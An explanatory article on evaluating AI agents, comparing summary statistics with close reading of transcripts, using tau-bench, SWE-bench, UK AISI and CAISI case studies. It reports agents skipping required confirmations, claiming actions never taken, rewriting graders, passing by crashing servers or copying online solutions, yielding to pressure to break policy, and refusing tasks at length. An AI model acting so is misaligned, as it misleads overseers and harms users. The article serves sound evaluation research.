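# Summary statistics and close reading of transcripts in the oversight of AI agents

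## What a transcript is and what a summary statistic is

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions with little human help. Its core is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. An ordinary program gives the model the task, carries out the actions it requests, and feeds back the results. Businesses use agents to repair software, search the web and serve customers. The people responsible for an agent need to know how it behaves, and they have two main sources of evidence. One is statistics over many runs, where a run is one attempt at a task or one working session with a user. The other is the transcript, the full record of a single run, which a person can read.

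Reading transcripts is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in October 2025, is based on 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many of the transcripts are longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 4,260 hours to read 6,390 transcripts of that length, which is over two years of full-time work. Summary statistics take little time to compute once the runs exist, but they leave out most of what happened. A team with limited reviewer hours therefore needs to know what each method catches and how to divide the hours between them.

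### One run, from instruction to grade

A language model only produces text, so an agent acts through tools, which are functions that search a database, run a command or issue a refund. The model requests one by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the function and the values to use. The surrounding program, which developers call a scaffold or harness, runs the function and adds its output to the record. The model then receives the updated record and writes its next message. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit on length, time or cost. The same model can produce different results with a different scaffold, so *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats an evaluation as a test of the two together.

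The following run is invented, but it copies the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, the agent has a written policy and a set of tools, and a program grades the result.

The transcript opens with a system message containing the shop's policy and the list of tools. The policy allows returns only for delivered orders. It also requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. In her first message, the customer writes that the kettle she bought leaks and that she wants to return it, and she asks how much money she will get back. In reasoning that the customer cannot see, the agent notes that it must first find her account. It then asks for her email address in the visible part of its reply, and she gives it.

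The next few messages pass between the agent and the tools, and the customer doesn't see them. The agent calls a lookup function with the email address, and the tool returns a customer number and an order number. The agent calls a second function with the order number and gets the contents of the order: a kettle at $39.90 and a toaster at $54.00, both delivered and paid for by credit card. The policy requires a summary and a question at this point. The agent instead calls the function that registers a return, filling in the order, the kettle and the card, and the tool responds with the new status, "return requested". The agent then tells the customer, for the first time, that it has registered the return and that $39.90 will go back to her card. She thanks it, and the conversation ends after twelve messages.

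A grading program now makes two checks. It compares the shop's database with the state that the task's author specified in advance (one kettle returned, money to that card), and it searches the agent's messages for the figure 39.90. Both checks succeed, so the run scores 1. If either had failed, it would have scored 0. The missing confirmation does not affect the score. Yao and colleagues point out this gap in their own grading, using an unconfirmed return as the example. They accept it because comparing databases is fast and replaces noisy human judgement.

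A transcript can also mislead a reader about the outcome. If the return function had failed, the agent might still have written that the money was on its way, and a reader who skimmed the conversation might have believed it. The database would have shown that the return had not gone through. Anthropic similarly distinguishes an agent's closing message that a flight is booked from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

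*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides such a record into inputs (everything the agent has before it acts), execution (the loop of messages, tool calls and tool outputs) and outputs (the final submission and its grading). It recommends including the grader's rules and verdict, because graders also make mistakes. Real records are often less complete than the invented one. Whether they include the model's reasoning depends on the model and the set-up (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*). The instructions may be split among the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, so it takes some work to establish what the agent was given. In the literature, a "log", "trace" or "trajectory" is usually a transcript, sometimes with timestamps, error codes and other technical data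 attached.

### From many runs to one number

Suppose the shop writes 100 tasks of this sort and runs the agent five times on each, producing 500 transcripts and 500 scores. If 400 of the scores are 1, the agent has a pass rate of 80 percent. Nobody has to open a transcript to compute a pass rate. The UK AI Security Institute reports average pass rates more often than any other result, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute's *Log Files*, part of the manual for its testing software Inspect, describes log files of several gigabytes from which a user can load the overall scores, or a short summary of each run, without loading the rest.

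An agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so evaluators also use two measures that take repeated tries into account. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k tries succeed. Evaluators average both over the tasks in the set. The first suits work where one good answer is enough and a test can pick it out, such as a program that either runs or does not. Yao and colleagues introduced the second for work like customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

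pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of its tries at every task fails five times in a row with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so its pass@5 is 99.97 percent. It succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, so its pass^5 is about 33 percent, and a seller could honestly quote either figure.

Even the term "pass rate" needs checking, because it can mean success in any of several attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's study of the 6,390 transcripts uses it for the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, which is pass@10. An agent with a 10 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt has a pass@10 of about 65 percent. The formulas also assume that attempts are independent, which may not be true. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage by looking through the history of code changes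 left over from earlier trials.

Evaluators don't know p, so they must estimate pass^k from a handful of runs. Yao and colleagues use the fraction of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five qualify, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22 percent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33 percent, but with so few runs this method overestimates pass^5 on average.

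An agent with an 80 percent pass rate on 100 tasks might always pass 80 of them and always fail the other 20, or it might pass each task 80 percent of the time. For the first agent, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80 percent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates cannot separate predictable failure from random failure. Their measure, outcome consistency, averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. They ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two tests, and found low to modest consistency in all of them. With the first agent, 20 tasks account for every failure, and a reviewer may be able to explain them by reading a few transcripts from each. With the second, any task can fail, so it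 is more useful to compare a successful and a failed run of the same task.

### Outcome statistics, process statistics and close reading

All the numbers so far are outcome statistics, which use only final results. Process statistics use the steps an agent took to reach those results. The simplest are counts, such as the number of messages, tool calls, errors or tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Another is the tool call rate, the share of the agent's messages that contain a tool call. The UK AI Security Institute had instructed its agents to call a tool at every turn, so a rate well below 100 percent meant that a model was not working as the scaffold required. A cluster of very long transcripts also helped the researchers establish that one model had not engaged with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts, all of which the pass rate counted as ordinary failures.

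Process statistics can also compare runs with each other. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent uses the same mix of actions each time it attempts a task, and separately whether it takes them in the same order. The mix varied much less than the order. An agent may therefore earn the same grade on two runs through different sequences of actions, which makes it harder to audit how the agent reached its results.

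The refund run looks fine by these measures, with five agent messages, three tool calls and no errors. A program could catch the missing confirmation if someone thought to write a rule for it, such as requiring a customer message between the order lookup and the return. But even that rule would accept a message in which the customer did not say yes.

Close reading means that a person reads one transcript in order, with the task and its rules at hand, to judge what the agent did and why. Someone who reads the refund run alongside the policy will notice the fault at the ninth message, where the agent registers the return, and can judge how serious it is. The customer had asked for exactly this return, so she lost nothing, but if her order had contained two kettles, the same habit could have sent back the wrong one. In its comparison of methods, Anthropic says that manual review catches subtle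 problems that automated checks miss, but lists as drawbacks the time it takes, uneven coverage, reviewer fatigue and differences between reviewers. A reviewer who finds a scoring error can correct the run's score in Inspect, which keeps the old value, records who changed it and why, and recalculates the totals.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

One transcript with a skipped confirmation proves that the agent can skip confirmations, but it doesn't show how often the agent does so. The share of all runs in which a behaviour occurs is called its prevalence. Since people cannot read every run, they often use a scanner, which is software that searches transcripts for a pattern, either by applying fixed rules or by asking a language model a question. The scanner flags transcripts that may contain the behaviour. Two measures of how good the flags are are precision, the share of flagged cases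 that are true cases, and recall, the share of true cases that the scanner flags.

Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench by hand and judged 25 defective, for instance because the answer key contradicted the written policy. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the transcript of a failed run, the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the task was at fault. They counted tasks rather than runs, but the arithmetic is the same.

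| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Prevalence is 25 out of 50, or 50 percent. Precision is 23 out of 35, or 66 percent, and recall is 23 out of 25, or 92 percent. Treating every flag as correct would have put prevalence at 70 percent. The column headings also depend on human judgement. Amazon researchers had checked the same 50 tasks by hand and marked 24 as defective, and the two teams agreed on only 41 of the 50.

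Precision depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. In the table, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of 25 sound tasks, a false alarm rate of 48 percent. If a scanner with that false alarm rate and the same recall searched 10,000 runs for a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of them, it would flag 92 of the 100 true cases and 4,752 runs without the behaviour. A reviewer would open about 53 flagged transcripts for each true case. Reading only the flagged transcripts is enough to work out the scanner's precision, but to estimate its recall, someone also has to spend hours reading transcripts that it passed over. In the table, the two defective tasks that GPT-5 missed are among the 15 in the "Not flagged" row.

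## Starting with the statistics: what they show and what they hide

A shop choosing between two models for its customer-service agent wants to know which makes fewer mistakes. To find out, it has to compare their error rates across many runs, because a single transcript can't show a rate. Statistics are also the only way to find out whether an agent has become worse since its developer last updated the model, or whether it succeeds more often in runs where it checks its own work.

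### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose one model skips the required confirmation in 2 percent of its runs and the other in 4 percent. The shop doesn't know these figures and has to estimate them from samples, which vary by chance. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison around two conventions. A significance level of 5 percent means that if the models were equally good, the comparison would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80 percent means that if the difference is real, the comparison will detect it four times in five. Under these conventions, the number of runs the shop needs from each model is about

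n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two conventions. For rates of 2 and 4 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per model. Someone who reads 40 transcripts from each model will find, on average, 0.8 faults by the better one and 1.6 by the worse. In 43 percent of such samples, the worse model will have no more faults than the better one. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect, about 135 per model for rates of 2 and 10 percent.

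The same calculation applies to drift, with one agent's runs from March and June in place of runs from two models. But it treats the runs as independent, and repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. As a result, 1,140 runs spread over a few dozen tasks provide less information than runs on 1,140 different requests.

Overall scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in open-source software and automated tests check the repair. They ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and settings through the whole set ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. They changed nothing between rounds, yet each combination's best round beat its worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who announces a 2-point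 gain from a single round may therefore be reporting noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a real 2-point gain takes about nine rounds per agent, or 4,500 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 rounds.

They also traced where the variation comes from. In one pair of runs, the same model wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second it searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both runs used the setting that should, in theory, make a model's output identical every time.

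Kirgis and colleagues recommend linking a behaviour to success by first comparing how common it is in passed and failed runs. If an agent cheats almost only in runs that it fails anyway, the cheating hardly inflates its score. The next step is to calculate a risk ratio by dividing the success rate in runs with the behaviour by the success rate in runs without it. If a coding agent succeeds in 90 percent of the runs in which it tests its own work and in 60 percent of the others, the ratio is 1.5. This doesn't prove that testing helps, since the agent may run tests mainly on easy tasks. Statistical controls for task and model reduce that problem, but a causal claim needs an experiment, such as telling the agent to test its work in a random half of the runs.

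### Inconsistency behind a good average

Even a precise average can be misleading about how dependable a model is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. That chance averaged 85.8 percent for the same five models.

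Small differences in average scores became large ones on the 16-answer measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent on single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent, a gap of 6.6 points. On the 16-answer measure, they scored 63.0 and 92.4 percent, a gap of 29.4 points. If every answer by Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 91.2 percent chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 23 percent of the time, not 63.0 percent, so its errors must cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

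These questions are harder for models than everyday ones, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed. They also require only a single reply and no tools. Agents take many steps and can be far less consistent. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes an expense-claim task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started in the same state each time. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average pass rate of 34.4 percent. Over five tries, it solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once and 15.5 percent every time.

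### Passes that conceal bad work

A coding agent can pass the tests by finding the cause of a fault and fixing it, or by trying variations until one happens to work. Both runs score 1. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to count the successes that came from poor work. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models, using the same scaffold, on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their software labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. For each task, it merges several successful runs into a map of routes known to work. It then scores other runs of that task on how much of the map they cover and whether their steps come in a sensible order. Only 47 tasks had the five successful runs needed for a map, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 had passed.

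The software rated 20.2 percent of these passes as ideal and 69.1 percent as solid. Sahoo and colleagues call the remaining 10.7 percent, or 122 runs, Lucky Passes. In 42 of them the agent repeated itself until something worked, and in 41 it made a partial fix that passed because the tests did not cover the rest. Another 19 were short runs in which the agent never checked its fix, and five were very long and unfocused. The last 15 took an unusual but valid route, so they arguably don't belong in the group. Without them the share falls to 9.4 percent.

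The cutoff is also a choice. It is the value that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot of 278 runs, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a pass that looks like a failure until the final test. The differences between models are more informative than the overall share. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9 percent of its runs, and 0.5 percent of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3 percent, and 18.7 percent of those passes were lucky. GPT-4.1 had the highest lucky share, at 23.2 percent. Failing runs were also 58 percent more likely than passing ones to involve files outside the known routes.

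Tests can also accept code that the owners of the software would reject. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified; 265 of these had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a model or a person had written the code. As a check on their consistency, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 percent of them.

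METR therefore treats 68 percent as the maximum, so a model scores 50 percent if the maintainers approve 34 percent of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug.

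Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not revise its code after criticism. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and it is less clear whether the gap grows with newer models. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that difference shrinks when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period. The maintainers read finished code rather than transcripts, so the study is evidence about what automated tests miss in a result, but it doesn't measure how much a reader would learn from the agent's steps.

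In customer service, the steps an agent takes can do harm even when it completes the task. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, the test whose design the refund example copies. They had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the policy and mark six kinds of fault, including breaking a rule, misstating a rule to the customer, inventing data, and claiming actions the agent had not taken. Depending on the model and the type of business, between 27 and 78 percent of the successes contained at least one fault. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 had a higher pass rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68 against 61 percent. When only faultless successes counted, Kimi-K2-Thinking led with 27 percent, against 16 percent for Mistral-Large-3.

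Cao and colleagues then checked all 131 airline-task successes that GPT-5 had marked as faulty, and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them, depending on the model. This check measures precision and doesn't estimate how many faults GPT-5 missed. The method also counts a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden refund, so the 78 percent is not a rate of serious harm.

Failures also differ in seriousness. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score 0, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the code.

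### Failures that the test causes

Some failures come from faults in the test or its setup rather than from the agent. The airline tasks with defective answer keys are one example, and Kirgis and colleagues list several more. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 percent. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17 percent. On one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10 percent just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. OpenAI adds that coding tests from real projects can reject a different solution that works equally well, because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change.

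Wynne and Ududec found a fault of another kind in 6,390 cybersecurity runs at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The runs used nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025 by two developers, labelled A and B. The 71 tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag, for instance by breaking into a system or taking a program apart. The agent had a command line, Python, two tools for analysing compiled programs, and a submit tool that checked whether a proposed flag was right and allowed unlimited guesses. Whenever the model wrote a message without a tool call, the scaffold prompted it to continue. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

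The pass rates looked unremarkable. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of them at least once in ten tries.

The team then read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 had refused some tasks outright or run into policy warnings from their developer. A1, B2 and B3 had started and later given up by declaring the task impossible, asking the user for help, or summarising their progress and making no more tool calls. Among the other models, A4 kept switching between approaches and B1 repeated the same tool calls. The selection could not show how common each behaviour was, so the team began to count them.

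They first looked at transcript length. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes. But about 30 percent of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long. The team looked into these and found that 95 percent of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had usually typed this sentence into the submit tool, which treats any text as a guess. It was then told its answer was wrong, refused again, and repeated this for hundreds of messages.

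B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75 percent of their messages, and two models did so in fewer than 50 percent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study. Messages without tool calls led to many instructions to continue, which used up part of these models' limited context windows and may have made them perform worse.

Tool-call counts confirmed the trouble with B4. It called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. On seven of ten tasks that no model solved, it hardly used the command line or Python.

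The first reading had also suggested that models write at length when they give up. The median message length was nearly 1,000 characters for A1, B2 and B3, and 100 or less for the other models. On the ten unsolved tasks, long messages became more frequent as the run went on and tended to coincide with gaps in tool use. One of A1's long messages begins, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration".

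Finally, the team searched the transcripts for specific phrases. A stock refusal sentence appeared in 30 percent of B4's transcripts and 10 percent of B5's, and a usage-policy warning appeared in 31 percent of B5's. B5 was one of the two models with the best pass rate, 55 percent, but that figure may be too low as well.

Since refused runs count as failures, a model that refuses a share r of its runs and succeeds in a share p of the rest has an average pass rate of

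(1 − r) × p

Suppose B4 refuses 30 percent of its 710 runs and succeeds in 40 percent of the runs it attempts. It then succeeds in about 199 of the remaining 497, so its pass rate over all 710 runs is 28 percent. Dividing 28 percent by 0.7 gives back the 40 percent, but that figure estimates B4's success rate on all the tasks only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others.

Refusals lower the share of tasks a model solves at least once in ten tries, and the size of the drop depends on how the refusals are spread across tasks. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on every real attempt solves 65 percent of the tasks at least once if it never refuses. If it refuses a random 30 percent of its tries, the figure is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52 percent. If it refuses the same 30 percent of tasks every time, the figure is 46 percent. UK AISI could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it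 had never attempted.

The right number depends on the question. A company that wants to use B4 for security work gets nothing from a refused run, so 28 percent is the accurate figure for its purposes. An evaluator who asks what an attacker could do with B4 after getting around the refusals needs the 40 percent figure.

Almost all the evidence came from process statistics that take seconds to compute, and none of it was visible in the pass rates. But the team had read transcripts before deciding what to count, and had to read them again to interpret the counts. For example, a model that guessed flags at random could also have called the submit tool 60,000 times. Wynne and Ududec regret not following a fixed protocol in their first reading, because it would have let them estimate how common each problem was.

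Their last check also shows how easily a small sample misses things. They had another language model search ten failed transcripts per model for refusals and similar statements, and it found almost none for B5. If one transcript in ten contains a refusal, a random sample of ten will contain none 35 percent of the time.

### Whether only outcomes matter

Some people will object that none of this matters if the agent produces the right result. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" principle. On this view, an unexpected shortcut is a sign of ability, evaluators shouldn't prescribe a method, and anyone worried about dangerous actions can write a separate test for them. This is persuasive for some work. If a program has to run only once and there is a reliable check of its output, a clumsy way of producing it wastes only time and money.

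Kirgis and colleagues reply that passing a test is not the same as doing the job. Nobody needs the refunds in τ-bench, where the customers are simulated, or the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which human programmers made long ago. A score is useful only for predicting what the agent will do with other customers and other code. The 41 partial fixes that Sahoo and colleagues found passed only because of gaps in particular tests, and there is little reason to expect partial fixes to pass elsewhere. Scores can also underestimate an agent. B4's failures are weak evidence of what it could do if someone got it to stop refusing.

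There is some evidence that process and outcome are correlated. Given one passing and one failing run, a version of the AgentLens score that ignores the result ranks the passing run higher about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this compares runs on the same set of tasks. The evidence would be stronger if models with many Lucky Passes also failed more often on new kinds of work.

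Separate tests for dangerous actions are worth having, but someone has to think of an action before testing for it. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about shortcuts, since agents have already rewritten the code that grades them in ways the designers did not foresee. UK AISI is also unlikely to have written a test in advance for a model that types its refusals into the answer box.

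## Reading one transcript closely: how it is done and what it finds

Someone who reads a run from start to finish can notice faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if they know what the agent should have done.

### What to collect before reading

The reader of a transcript needs the task as the agent received it, the rules, the solution the task's author intended, and the grade. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a run in its own records that shows why the intended solution matters. In the test, CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a particular known flaw. Here the flaw allowed a specially written request to trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so the run passed. A reader who did not know the intended solution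 would see only that the agent had taken down the server as required.

The exact wording of the rules also matters. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) describes two mistakes in the centre's own instructions. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. A reader who applied that rule strictly would have failed honest runs. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI had not told agents to stay away from published solutions. Some agents found the answers online, and a reader would have had no written rule to cite against them.

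CAISI's transcript-reviewing software, which uses language models, raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote the instructions. The software had also had difficulty determining from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and it flagged legitimate solutions as suspicious until CAISI gave it write-ups of the intended solutions. A person without the same information is likely to make similar mistakes.

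How much material a reader must collect depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agent's actions may be enough to show that it has a capability, but to judge that it cheated, a reader also needs its full instructions and constraints.

### Finding the first departure

The reader then goes through the messages in order and marks the first step where the agent departs from the task, because later errors often follow from that one. Suppose the agent in the refund example copies one digit of the order number wrongly. The lookup returns another customer's order, which is still in transit, so the agent applies the policy correctly and refuses the return. Someone who reads in order will find the wrong digit, but someone who starts from the refusal may conclude that the agent misunderstands the returns policy and waste a day rewriting it.

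Reading past the agent's first departure from a rule or request is worthwhile because the agent may later notice and correct the error. Notes are most useful if they give the message number, the rule or request at issue, and what the agent did. They should also separate the agent's statements from the tools' output, since an agent can report a success that never happened.

### Deciding whether the agent or the test was at fault

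In their study of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues wrote a procedure for telling agent faults from test faults. For each failed run, the reader first checks whether the agent clearly broke an explicit rule in the policy, and then whether it ignored something central that the customer had asked for. If it did either, the agent is at fault. Otherwise, the reader looks for a flaw in the test. The answer key may contradict the policy or depend on data that the tools did not return, or the request may have several reasonable readings, only one of which matches the key. The reader attributes the failure to the test only if such a flaw is the best explanation.

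This order of checks can hide errors in the test. If the agent broke a rule and the answer key was also wrong, the run counts against the agent, and the wrong key goes unnoticed until an agent that follows the policy also fails. The procedure also misses tasks that pass bad work, such as the unconfirmed return, because it applies only to failures.

To find suspect tasks, the team searched runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for tasks with success rates below 5 percent and tasks that the more capable models failed relatively often. The second pattern is suspicious because an agent that follows the policy exactly will be marked wrong if the answer key contradicts the policy. The team used the results to refine the procedure, had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply it, and then checked the tasks by hand.

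Nine of the 25 tasks judged faulty had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when none of the policy's accepted reasons applied. Eight had ambiguous instructions. One of these did not specify which reservation the customer wanted to cancel, and in another the language model playing the customer confused the direction of the flight. The remaining eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a ticket but not the cabin.

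Averaged over the 13 models, pass^5 (the chance of succeeding five times in a row) was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6 percent. Even an excellent agent could hardly have scored above 50 percent on the original test.

The models might not score 40.0 percent on a repaired test, though. Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks instead of correcting them, and corrected versions might be harder or easier than the 25 remaining tasks. Their search also started from tasks that agents fail, which made it more likely to find flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them.

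### How far careful readers agree

After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues learned that researchers at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks by hand, so they could compare four sets of verdicts: their own ("Princeton" in the table, after the lead author's university), Amazon's, and those of the two language models.

| First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both flagged | Only first | Only second | Neither | Agreed |
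|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Amazon | 20 | 5 | 4 | 21 | 41 of 50 |
| Princeton | GPT-5 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 36 of 50 |
| Princeton | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 40 of 50 |
| Amazon | GPT-5 | 22 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 35 of 50 |
| Amazon | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 17 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 40 of 50 |

The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, much better than the roughly 25 expected if they had flagged 25 and 24 tasks at random. On the other nine, nearly one in five, careful people with the policy and the answer key in front of them reached opposite verdicts. One disagreement looks like an oversight by Amazon's team. Two of the tasks have the same flaw, an answer key that grants the customer a certificate without the change or cancellation that the policy requires, but Amazon's team flagged only one of them.

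Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 96 percent and a precision of 73 percent against the Princeton verdicts, somewhat better than GPT-5 on each measure. Both models found almost every faulty task but also flagged many sound ones. Some of those flags may have been correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged every task that Amazon's team had flagged, including the four that the Princeton team considered sound. If Amazon's team was right about those four, the model's precision rises to 85 percent.

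### Turning notes into a rubric

To apply notes on single runs to many runs, the reader turns them into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. Kirgis and colleagues compare this process to a funnel. The reader starts with a broad question, reads some transcripts, finds cases where the question works badly, and adds conditions until the question distinguishes those cases. When using AI reviewers, CAISI also found it useful to include examples of what should not count as well as what should, and to treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a rule was unclearly worded.

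In the airline study, for example, the broad question was whether customers could talk an agent into breaking company policy. Under the final rubric, a run counts only if a clear rule forbids what the customer wants, the customer presses for it anyway, and the agent then gives in. The rubric excludes runs where the agent wrongly cancels a booking before the customer has applied any pressure, because that is a different mistake.

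Kirgis and colleagues had a language model apply this rubric to 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer has instructions to push for a forbidden outcome. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that chose between them on pass^5 alone would not have known this. With only 13 tasks, the factor of four is a rough estimate, but a difference of that size would matter a lot once real customers learned that the agent often gives in when they persist.

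### From reading to controlled tests

A reader who finds the same behaviour in many transcripts still doesn't know what causes it. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) went further than most by testing each of their readings with an experiment. They built nine simulated online marketplaces in which agents shop for a user. Each request, such as one for the lightest laptop under a certain price, has exactly one best product. Each marketplace has a neutral version and one that steers shoppers towards other products with common sales tactics, such as sponsored slots, discount badges and prices that rise late in the purchase. Across five models, agents bought the best product in 78.6 percent of runs in the neutral version and 17.3 percent in the steering version.

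These rates do not explain why the agents chose badly, so the team drew 200 of the 1,560 runs at random, from both versions and all five models. One researcher read a subset without fixed categories and noted where the agent's reasoning or actions departed from the request. The team organised these notes into a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every transcript. Did the agent add a priority the user had not stated? How many products and result pages did it look at, and what reason did it give for stopping? Had it opened the page of the best product? Was an important fact missing, misread or forgotten when the agent made the purchase?

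The same researcher then annotated all 200 transcripts, a second researcher reviewed the annotations, and the two resolved disagreements by discussion. Software extracted facts recorded in the action log, such as which pages the agent had visited. This is careful work, but the second researcher checked existing labels instead of labelling the transcripts independently, which makes it easy to go along with the first researcher. Li and colleagues do not report how often the two disagreed. They call the review exploratory and base none of their conclusions on how often a behaviour appeared in it.

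From the reading, the team suspected that agents stop searching too early, invent priorities, and buy before checking the facts. They tested these suspicions one at a time.

In the first test, researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Before the move, agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Agents had seen and rejected the product in most runs before the move, so the slot did more than make it easier to find. The evidence that agents stop searching early is stronger in a larger marketplace with 88 pages of results. There, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort stopped on the first page and missed the best product in all 50 runs with steering.

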